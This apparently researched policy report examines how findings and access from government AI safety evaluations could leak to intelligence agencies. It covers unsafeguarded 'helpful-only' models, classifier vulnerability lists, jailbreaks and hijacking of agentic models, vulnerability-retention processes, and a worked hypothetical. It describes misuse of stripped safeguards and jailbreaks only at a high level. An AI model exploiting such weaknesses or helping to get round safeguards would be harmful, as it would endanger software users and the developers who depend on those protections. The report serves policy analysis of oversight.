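# Information Barriers Between Government AI Evaluators and Intelligence Agencies

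## What do government AI evaluators see, and what is an information barrier?

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test AI models for weak safeguards and for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at designing biological weapons. They often test unreleased models, and often versions whose safety features the developer has switched off. Evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a computer network so that someone can fix the model or the network, but an intelligence agency may want to use the same model to break in. An information barrier, or firewall, is a legal, organisational or technical rule that stops information or access given for one purpose from reaching people who would use it for another.

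The overlap drew wide attention in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic unveiled Mythos but withheld it from public release because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. In June, Executive Order 14409 gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding which systems are "covered frontier models", meaning models above a classified threshold of cyber capability (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

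The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also protects the US government's national security systems. The country's civilian evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Department of Commerce announced the change in June 2025 in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name now on its NIST page, though it made its agreements with developers as CAISI. Britain's evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its signals intelligence agency is GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre. In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act allows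 the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models itself or have independent experts do so (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*).

### Why evaluators get more than customers

Customers use a model with its filters on and a cap on the number of queries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is a poor basis for a test because the filters can hide the full extent of what the model can do, and the cap can leave too few runs for a statistically significant result. The serious error is a false negative, in which the test misses a dangerous capability. Testing the commercial product also comes too late to affect the decision to release it. Company publications do not fill the gap. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,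 2026), they rarely give the exact conditions of a company's own tests or make clear whether it softened or withheld bad results.

Developers have their own reasons to agree. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, lists the benefits of outside assessment as confirmation of safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise. Private testing firms can supply much of that, but a government can add knowledge that is not public. UK AISI says state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to apply such knowledge to national security risks. Microsoft gave a similar reason for joining CAISI's programme. Its chief responsible AI officer told CNN that the company tests its own models regularly, but that CAISI offers "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). A company cannot easily judge whether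 its model would help a foreign state's hackers if it does not know what those hackers can already do. Intelligence agencies are the most likely to know this, so a government evaluator's advantage over private testing firms depends on its ties to those agencies.

Agreements mostly determine how much access evaluators get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining the word, and gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Actual tests can be much shorter. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

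### The levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into black-box (the tester sends queries and reads the outputs), grey-box (the tester also sees or adjusts some of the internals) and white-box (the tester sees all the internals and can retrain the model towards a goal they choose). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, builds on that scheme. It considers only private evaluators, but a civil servant given the same account or file as a contractor sees the same things.

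The public interface is the lowest level of access. It shows how the finished product behaves, including what it refuses to do. Evaluators at this level learn only what a paying customer could learn about the company, so an intelligence agency could get the same information without them.

People with access to an unreleased model can see what the developer will soon be able to sell and get some idea of when. Testers may also get checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A series of checkpoints can show how quickly a capability is growing. Under the executive order, a developer may give the US government a qualifying model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This gives safety testers time to look for faults, but it would also give anyone else with access a head start.

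Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version has had no refusal training, and the developer can turn off the classifiers too. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, published in May 2026. The tester learns what the model can do when it never refuses and, at this level of access and above, also has a working tool. Charnock and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as an extreme case, but their example of an evaluator using the helpful-only version to assist with a cyberattack is the relevant one here.

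Some tests examine the safeguards themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with details of the safeguards' architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities and the scores the classifiers assign. Anyone with that material has a good idea of where the public product's filters fail.

Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They help a tester distinguish refusal or poor effort from inability, and spot dangerous lines of reasoning that the final answer leaves out. Charnock and colleagues count raw traces as part of black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues treat them as more sensitive and put them one tier up, in grey-box access. An agreement that allowed "black-box access" without defining it would therefore leave unclear whether the tester may see them.

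Access to a model's internals reveals more about the company's engineering. Even log-probabilities, the figures a model assigns to each fragment of text it might produce next, can allow a tester to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture. Activations, which record the model's internal states, and gradients, the signals that training uses to change it, make reverse engineering easier still, in some circumstances even of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's servers, limits or logs. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, and much of what such access offers can be provided through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's machines. It is therefore possible, but not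 documented, that a government evaluator would hold its own copy of the weights. CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments, but it is unclear from NIST's announcement whether the weights go there.

An outsider can learn more about a company from its internal documents than from any amount of querying its models. Charnock and colleagues list the composition of the training data, the settings and tools of the deployed system, the company's own test results and the design of its safeguards, including its rules on which employees can access what. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Hurel and colleagues include server and network specifications. A full internal test report may also contain hazardous details, for instance about particular pathogens.

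Neither list of access types includes customers' conversations with a model. Evaluators could still see information about users indirectly, through samples of post-training data if the developer trains on conversations, or through internal reports on misuse.

### Four relations with an intelligence agency

Intelligence collection means gathering information by or for an intelligence agency to serve the agency's own missions, as distinct from testing a model for safety. Discussions of AI access often blur this distinction. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access by governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders, but its "governments" category includes both safety testers and intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency can relate to an evaluator and the models it tests in at least four ways.

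An intelligence agency can lend an evaluator expertise. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Mexican news report that draws on the Associated Press, puts CAISI's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. An evaluator that small has to borrow from other agencies. NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. In October 2026 CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published joint advice on AI agents that take harmful actions nobody told them to take, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. Agencies can supply information or expertise without getting any of the developer's information in return, which is a one-way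 flow.

An intelligence agency can buy a model and use it. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One pointed out that this could mean use through a company's service, a copy inside a government system or security testing. Kosiba did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. The New York Times, citing current and former officials, had reported that the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. In such arrangements, the company knows its customer and can argue over terms. Anthropic refused to relax limits on certain military uses, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, which led to a court case.

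An intelligence agency can receive the evaluator's findings. Proof that a safeguard fails is useful both to the people who will repair it and to anyone who wants to get past it before they do. Flaws in cryptography are one example. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that in December 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies said American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They did not name the systems. The discoveries came from the companies, not an evaluator, and the agencies' stated purpose was to speed up repairs. But an agency that also reads foreign communications could use the same knowledge for that purpose. Publishing a finding limits this advantage because everyone learns of it. However, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports, citing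 unnamed people, that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments.

Finally, the agency can use the evaluator's access for its own missions. Its staff might run an unreleased model without safeguards against a real target during what the developer believes is a safety test, or take over the evaluator's account after the test ends.

An information barrier between evaluators and intelligence agencies is meant to control how findings are passed on and access is borrowed. Lending and buying are legitimate, but they make that control harder. A specialist on loan from an agency learns the findings by doing the work, without any document changing hands, and still knows them after returning to the agency. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar worry about evaluators who carry tacit knowledge from one company to the next.

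Purchases also make it hard to prove that an agency misused evaluation access. Suppose someone found signs that an agency had used a developer's model to look for vulnerabilities in a foreign network. If the agency is also a customer, it can say it used the access it bought. Only a record linking the task to a specific account and model version would settle the matter, and the developer may not be able to see that record if the test ran in a classified environment. The content of the queries might not help much either, because a good test of hacking ability uses queries similar to those used in real hacking.

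### Four kinds of barrier

Barriers can act on people, data, access or use. A barrier on people governs who may work on which side. For example, a tester who has handled an unreleased model might have to wait a year before taking a job at an intelligence agency. Brundage and colleagues propose similar cooling-off periods for moves between auditors and AI companies. A barrier on data governs what may leave the test. The evaluator might cut the prompts that defeated the safeguards before sending its report to other agencies. A barrier on access governs who can reach the model and for how long. For instance, the tester's account might stop working on the day the evaluation ends. A barrier on use, or purpose limitation, allows information to be used only for the purpose for which its owner gave it. An agency that learns of a flaw in a safeguard could then use that knowledge only to help fix it.

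Each kind of barrier leaves a gap. Removing prompts from a report does not stop a tester from running the live model for an agency, and closing the tester's account does not retract findings already written up. A waiting period for staff does not stop them from emailing information. A limit on use leaves the information with the people it is meant to restrain, so it works only if someone can detect a breach, which requires audit trails that an outsider can read. Findings therefore mainly need barriers on data and use, while borrowed access needs barriers on access and people. Some technical measures, such as secure enclaves (sealed computing environments that let a tester run checks without copying what is inside), limit both access and data.

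Most of these tools come from commercial practice. Charnock and colleagues borrow staff screening, separated duties, nondisclosure agreements, supervised reading rooms and expiring accounts from industries where outside auditors routinely see trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk, from model theft to persistent access, and likewise assume that the danger is a thief, a careless tester or a rival. For a government evaluator, the party on the other side of the barrier is an arm of the same state with legal powers of its own, so a nondisclosure agreement protects a developer only as far as the law lets the evaluator refuse to share information with that party.

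## How could evaluation access become a source of intelligence?

Intelligence agencies could use an evaluation in at least six ways: keep the software flaws that a model finds, run the model for their own operations, exploit weaknesses in the model, read logs and customer data, learn about the company, or have the evaluator study foreign models for them. Public sources document no case in which an agency used a government evaluator's access to an unreleased model for an operation. The same sources do show agencies getting some of these things by other means, such as buying a model or receiving reports from its developer.

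### Software flaws found during a test

A model that is good at hacking finds flaws in other companies' software, and the number of flaws found has grown quickly. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an AI model first found a previously unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reported counts stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500 in open-source software. Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. That is the company's own count, but according to The CyberWire, Mozilla said a single Firefox update fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos.

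An agency that breaks into foreign networks wants flaws that nobody is repairing. An evaluation can supply them only if the testers point the model at real software, because flaws planted in practice software are of no use to the agency. Someone must then decide to delay telling the software's maker, or not to tell it at all. Agencies do keep some flaws that they find themselves. GCHQ (2018) announced that it sometimes judges that "retaining" a vulnerability is better for national security. On the public evidence, it is only conceivable that an agency has kept a flaw found in a model evaluation.

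Keeping a software flaw secret leaves every user exposed to anyone else who finds or steals it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the exploits used in the WannaCry attack came from those stolen from the NSA, according to Tech Monitor.

### How the United States and Britain decide which flaws to keep

Both countries have a procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. The American procedure is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. Ten departments and agencies sit on its Equities Review Board: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part as a component of Defense and runs the secretariat.

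A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that holds it notifies the secretariat, which asks the other agencies whether they have a stake in it. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, what intelligence it could yield, and how secrecy could harm American companies and alliances. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot, and an agency that loses the vote can contest the result. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

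The charter also requires agencies to "appropriately safeguard" information about vulnerabilities that private businesses and researchers have identified, according to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017). Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, welcomed the charter's publication but told FCW she was concerned that the process relied on executive action alone. A later president could therefore change the process without asking Congress.

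The charter does not mention AI models, but its scope depends on the flaw rather than the tool used to find it. On a plain reading, it therefore covers a browser flaw that CAISI's testers discover with a model under test. However, the charter exempts flaws that fall under agreements with partners or involve sensitive operations, and a classified annex sets out the details. If a developer's confidentiality agreement counted as a partner agreement, a clause written to protect the developer could exempt the flaw from the process. The charter also excludes the misuse of a product's features to make it behave in non-standard ways. That description could fit a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, in which case no board would have to consider whether to tell the developer.

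GCHQ runs the British process. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, from the office of the judge who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, describes three bodies. A technical panel of specialists from across the intelligence community advises on each flaw. A senior civil servant, usually from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chairs an Equity Board, which adds people from other departments when it needs them. The NCSC's chief executive chairs an oversight committee, which checks that the process works and can take disputed cases.

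GCHQ discloses flaws by default and may keep one secret only if there is "a clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. To decide, it considers whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much intelligence depends on it, and what damage an attacker could do if it stayed open. It reviews its decisions within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. The process exempts flaws that an ally has already assessed and passed on, and flaws in products that the maker no longer supports, according to GCHQ's published description.

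Whether the British process covers a flaw found in a UK AISI test depends on who is told about it. IPCO's annual report says that analysts at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government" may find vulnerabilities, but it defines an "equity" as a vulnerability known to GCHQ. If a UK AISI tester tells only the software's maker, the flaw never enters the process. But if the tester asks the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, for help getting it fixed, GCHQ knows about the flaw and retention becomes possible.

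In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defends keeping the NCSC inside an intelligence agency. He argues that if it were separate, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, and the NCSC would have less say in what happened to them. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a response from an alliance of technology companies, objects that the people who make these decisions come almost entirely from the intelligence community, and asks for seats for industry and non-governmental organisations. Levy's argument is good for flaws that GCHQ would have found anyway, but much weaker for flaws found in a civilian evaluation, which GCHQ might never have learned of if the evaluator had reported them directly to the maker.

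Neither process was designed to handle hundreds of flaws at a time. After two visits to GCHQ in 2019, the Commissioner found that it made careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far it assessed "the aggregate risk of these decisions over time". His oversight was voluntary then and has had a statutory basis since December 2022. AI also changes how likely someone else is to find the same flaw, which both processes take into account. Once the developer releases the model, any customer with enough access might find it too. That weakens the case for keeping the flaw secret for years, but an agency could still use it in the weeks before the release.

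### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

The United States now has another body that handles flaws found by AI. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), orders an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, discover and validate them, and distribute patches in order of priority. The administration launched it on 14 July 2026 as Gold Eagle. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (CNN, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the aim was to "deconflict and make sure resources are not being wasted". Participation is voluntary, whereas China requires technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government.

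The order leaves the size of the NSA's role unclear. It directs the Treasury secretary to form the clearinghouse "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director. The same sentence names the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but it is ambiguous about whether they help form the clearinghouse or only give advice. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reads it as saying that the Treasury forms the clearinghouse and consults the others. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) counts the NSA's director among the clearinghouse's members. On either reading, the NSA could receive findings through its parent department, the Department of War, which launched the clearinghouse together with the Departments of the Treasury and Homeland Security.

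Gold Eagle checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to tell vendors about flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and the Department of War sponsors the institute. As National Law Review explains, the law requires such institutes to be independent and free of conflicts of interest so that companies can trust them with sensitive data. Those rules mainly protect a company from its competitors and do not clearly protect it from the institute's sponsor.

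At the launch, the administration did not say which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The order does not require the clearinghouse to report every flaw to the maker, nor does it bar a participating department from using a flaw before the patch arrives. It also does not mention the equities process or tell CAISI to send its findings to the clearinghouse. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

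The clearinghouse is therefore a documented channel through which the government learns of flaws found by AI, and the NSA's director has a formal role in it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has kept a flaw that came through it.

### Running the model during the test period

An agency might want the model itself more than the testers' findings. If it had early access to a version without safeguards, it could use that version before foreign defenders had anything comparable. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), a paper from a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, calls cyber capabilities at the level of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for the national security agencies.

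The agency's staff would need a working account or control of the computers on which the test runs. Executive Order 14409 does little to restrict either to the testers. Section 3(b)(ii) provides for access by "the Federal Government", without naming an evaluator or saying that the access is for testing. It calls for "appropriate" requirements on matters including confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and use, but does not say which uses are appropriate. Any limit on the purpose of access has to come from the terms that each developer agrees with the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advised developers to scrutinise those terms before opting in. Section 2(c) directs Homeland Security to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure obtain covered frontier models for defence, where appropriate, so an official outside the evaluation team may have a legitimate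 reason to use the same model.

The NSA has reportedly used Mythos, but the reports do not say that it got the model through an evaluator. For now, it is only a possibility that an agency has used evaluation access to run operations.

### Weaknesses in the model itself

Many organisations build services on someone else's model, which exposes them to its weaknesses. If a foreign ministry uses an American model to sort its documents, an intelligence agency that knew how to make the model ignore its instructions might be able to access whatever the model can read. Evaluators learn about such weaknesses when they examine a developer's safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could deliberately misuse that knowledge.

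For an agency to exploit a weakness that evaluators find, someone has to leave it out of the report to the developer or delay that report. The weakness would stay usable longest in an open-weight model, which users download and run on their own machines. A developer can repair a closed model for every customer at once, but nobody can make users of an open-weight model replace their copies. An agency could go on exploiting some of the old copies even after the developer had fixed and published the flaw.

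No public evidence shows an agency exploiting a model's users in this way, but a case from June 2026 shows how quickly officials can act on news of a weakness. According to the America First Policy Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick learned that users could jailbreak Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June he barred the company from giving either model to foreign persons, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic cut off all users, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages, starting on 26 June. The institute mentions a "demonstration" of the jailbreak but does not say that a government evaluator carried it out. Even so, the case could reasonably make a developer worry that a weakness found in a safety test would lead to an export ban.

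### Logs, abuse reports and customer data

Evaluation logs record what the testers asked and how the model answered. An agency could use them to learn which approaches got past the safeguards and repeat the testers' work without having taken part. The logs are sensitive for the government as well. If the test runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read questions that reveal what the government's specialists know about foreign weapons or hackers. This gives agencies a good reason to want tests in classified environments.

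Abuse reports would interest an intelligence agency more directly. Developers investigate accounts that criminals or foreign states use for hacking, fraud or propaganda, and the results can identify people and methods. The government can get these reports from developers without going through an evaluator. SC Media reports that Anthropic has committed to giving federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, but SC Media does not say that this includes customers' conversations.

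An evaluator could receive customer data if it asked for samples of real use, for instance to check how often a classifier catches actual misuse. It would then hold private messages from people who had never heard of it, and an intelligence agency could request those messages or obtain them through staff on loan. Using invented or anonymised samples would remove most of this risk but make the test less realistic. There is no public evidence that an evaluator has passed customer data to an agency.

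### The company's plans, staff and foreign clients

An unreleased model and internal documents can reveal a company's plans, and the documents may also show who works on what. Counter-intelligence officers would want the names of staff with access to the most capable models, especially foreign nationals. Other analysts would want to know which foreign governments and companies intend to use the model. The executive order lets officials see who some of these clients are, since the government and the developer are to jointly choose the "trusted partners" for early access. Such information may conceivably have passed from an evaluator to an intelligence agency, but this has not been documented.

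Some people want intelligence agencies to receive information about AI companies' internal models directly. The America First Policy Institute argues that these companies' best internal models are about two months ahead of the public ones, and that officials should learn of new cyber capabilities no later than the companies' employees do. It also says that more than half of the researchers at the leading companies are foreign nationals, and treats some of them as a serious insider threat. Among other things, it proposes a regular report, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. The report would cover the capabilities of each company's best internal models, the computing power used to run them, and vulnerabilities in the models and infrastructure.

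The argument for such a report is that a government cannot prepare for a capability, or help a company protect it from theft, without knowing that it exists. But if the report went to both the NSA and CAISI, a barrier between them would serve no purpose, because both would already have the information. Companies would probably also write more cautiously if they knew an intelligence agency would read the report. This is a proposal, not current practice.

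Ropes & Gray points out that if a foreign developer submits a model to an American signals intelligence agency for classified evaluation, this may raise concerns in the developer's home country about national security and control of data. The French government, for example, might object to a test that a French company was willing to accept.

### Assessing foreign models

An evaluator can also serve intelligence agencies by studying other countries' AI. When the Commerce Department announced CAISI in June 2025, it said CAISI would assess the capabilities of "adversary" AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and follow the state of international AI competition. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. CAISI found the DeepSeek models less capable, easier to jailbreak, and easier to hijack when they acted as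 agents.

Testing a rival country's models resembles the work of a technical analyst at an intelligence agency, who also reports on the strengths and weaknesses of a rival's technology. Unlike the other routes, it doesn't require a developer to trust the evaluator. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so CAISI could test the models without asking. CAISI could then pass its analysis to an agency, along with any method for making the Chinese models misbehave.

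The task is documented and the results are published. The results are hard to describe as secret intelligence, since DeepSeek can read them and fix its models. That would change if an intelligence agency chose what to test and was the only recipient of the results. An unpublished method for hijacking a Chinese model, for example, would be useful against anyone running that model. There is no public evidence of such an arrangement, but it becomes harder to rule out if CAISI stops publishing, as officials reportedly told it to do in June 2026.

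This also affects American developers. Testers who learn how safeguards fail by examining American models will use that experience on Chinese ones, and they can't reasonably be asked to forget it. A developer may not object, but an evaluator known for intelligence analysis will have more trouble persuading foreign companies that it tests their models only for safety.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an American developer gives CAISI a covered frontier model, with the safeguards off, for 30 days before any trusted partner gets it. The model runs on the developer's servers. Two of the testers are specialists on loan from the NSA. The team uses the model to search widely used software for flaws and finishes with 40 previously unknown flaws, a full set of logs and a capability report.

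The developer may be able to see all 40 flaws in its own records and could warn the software's makers at once. The two NSA specialists also know about the flaws because they helped find them. CAISI chooses to send all 40 to Gold Eagle, so the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War can now get access to them. Gold Eagle removes 6 as duplicates and sends 24 to VINCE, where staff at the Software Engineering Institute contact the makers. The other 10 are on hold until someone confirms that they are real.

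The 24 flaws in VINCE are being fixed, but each stays usable until the maker writes a patch and customers install it. No equities board has to approve their use in the meantime, because the American process only covers whether to disclose flaws. Suppose the NSA wants to keep 3 of the remaining 10. If no exemption applies, it must submit them to the Equities Review Board. This process is meant to restrain secrecy, but it may also reveal the flaws to the CIA, the State Department, the Justice Department and the board's other members. If the board agrees to keep the 3 and the NSA shares them with GCHQ, GCHQ need not put them through its own process, because Britain exempts flaws assessed by an ally.

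The developer and CAISI hold the logs at first, and anyone who joined the test may have read them. Engineers at Gold Eagle might ask for extracts to confirm the 10 doubtful flaws. The logs contain the steps that led to all 40 flaws and the prompts that worked best, so deleting the flaws from a later report would not remove them from the government's files. The NSA could ask CAISI for a copy, and the executive order does not specify whether CAISI should agree. The logs contain no customers' conversations, because the testers wrote all the prompts.

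The capability report has the widest official readership. Before designating a covered frontier model, the NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. The report supporting the decision could go to all of them. It could also go to the Treasury, which helps run the benchmarking process, and to the developer, because the order says officials should share assessments with developers "as appropriate". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports, so findings on how easily the testers got round the safeguards could reach the officials who decide whether foreigners may use the model. An NSA official could read the same report and decide to buy the model. The NSA would then have its own account, so the end of the 30 days would not affect its access.

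## How are evaluators and intelligence agencies connected in the United States?

The US civilian evaluator, CAISI, has worked with the NSA since 2024, and since June 2026 the NSA's director has been responsible for deciding which models count as covered frontier models. Official documents establish some of the links between the two bodies, including the NSA's seat in an interagency testing group, the terms of CAISI's agreements with developers, the executive order, and a request that developers report incidents to both bodies. Unnamed officials are the source for other links, including the NSA's experiments with Mythos, the contents of the government's testing framework, and an instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

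### Civilian and classified testing in 2024 and 2025

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

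President Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 divided the work between civilian and classified testers. It made the institute developers' main contact in government and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests. It directed the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to develop classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks, and assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy. One practical reason for such a split is that a test that draws on secret knowledge of foreign hackers needs cleared staff and classified computers. But the NSA was still to coordinate its cyber tests with the institute.

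In November 2024, the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its founding members came from the departments of Defense (including the NSA), Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. An intelligence agency was therefore a formal member of the evaluator's working group from the start, but this does not show that NSA staff have handled a developer's unreleased model. The NSA probably still belongs to the taskforce, but NIST did not confirm this in May 2026, when it described the members only as interagency experts on national security.

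The Department of Commerce kept the main features of this design when it turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. Since then, CAISI's published mandate has included leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks and working with other agencies, including the intelligence community as a whole, on evaluation methods and the evaluations themselves.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, with terms renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the White House's AI Action Plan. It listed several purposes, including helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition". An intelligence analyst would also be interested in that competition,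 but evaluators don't need to understand it to find faults in a company's product.

Because the agreements allow classified tests and evaluators from across government, an NSA specialist could work with a CAISI tester, as in the hypothetical case above. NIST did not say which agencies had sent people or whether the NSA was among them. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", a stronger claim than NIST's statement that the agreements support such tests. It also quoted the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, calling CAISI the right home for this work within government.

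Days later, the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. Officials told CAISI's staff to take the page down but did not tell them why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The article does not report that the agreements ended.

### The dispute over a centre under the intelligence director

The page came down during an argument over who should test AI models. Shortly before Trump travelled to China in May, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, for The Washington Post, that his administration was split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role. Two people described the plan to them anonymously because it was not yet public. Another person called the argument between Commerce officials and national security aides a "knife fight".

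The Next Web reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cyber policy office, proposed a large AI evaluation centre within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. Commerce officials objected, partly because they thought companies would stop cooperating. A third group of aides opposed regulation whoever ran it. All of this comes from press reports, and the administration has not published the proposal.

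Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying it could weaken America's lead in AI. He signed a version on 2 June. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked draft, except that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. But The Next Web, citing a draft obtained by Axios, says that draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required reports from companies. The signed order does neither, so if that description is right, CAISI lost more than the LessWrong post suggests. The NSA gained the most from the signed order, which never mentions the intelligence director's office and so doesn't give it the proposed centre.

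### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Section 3 covers the tests and early access to models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the arrangements below.

| Task | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain a classified benchmark of cyber capability | The Treasury secretary, the NSA's director for the Department of War, and CISA's director for Homeland Security | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and NIST's director for Commerce |
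| Decide whether a model is covered | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director, and others in the Department of War |
| Design a voluntary framework for developers | The same three as for the benchmark | The same as for the benchmark |
| Choose the trusted partners for early access | The government and the developer together | No one named |

Suppose a company plans to give a new model to several banks on 1 December. During development, the company can ask the government whether the model is covered. Officials assess it against the classified benchmark, and the NSA's director makes the decision. If the model is covered, the company may give the government access as early as 1 November. The company and the government also choose which banks or other trusted partners receive it next.

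The public might have to wait much longer than 30 days. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, writes that the 30 days end at public release, but under the White House order they end at release to "other trusted partners". If the banks in the example had the model to themselves for a month, the government would have it two months before ordinary customers.

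The order does not mention CAISI. Commerce has input on the benchmark through NIST's director, but the NSA's director does not have to consult it before designating a model. A month before the order, NIST had described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact for testing commercial AI systems. The order does not cancel that role, so a developer could deal with both CAISI, under their agreement, and the NSA, under the order, over the same model.

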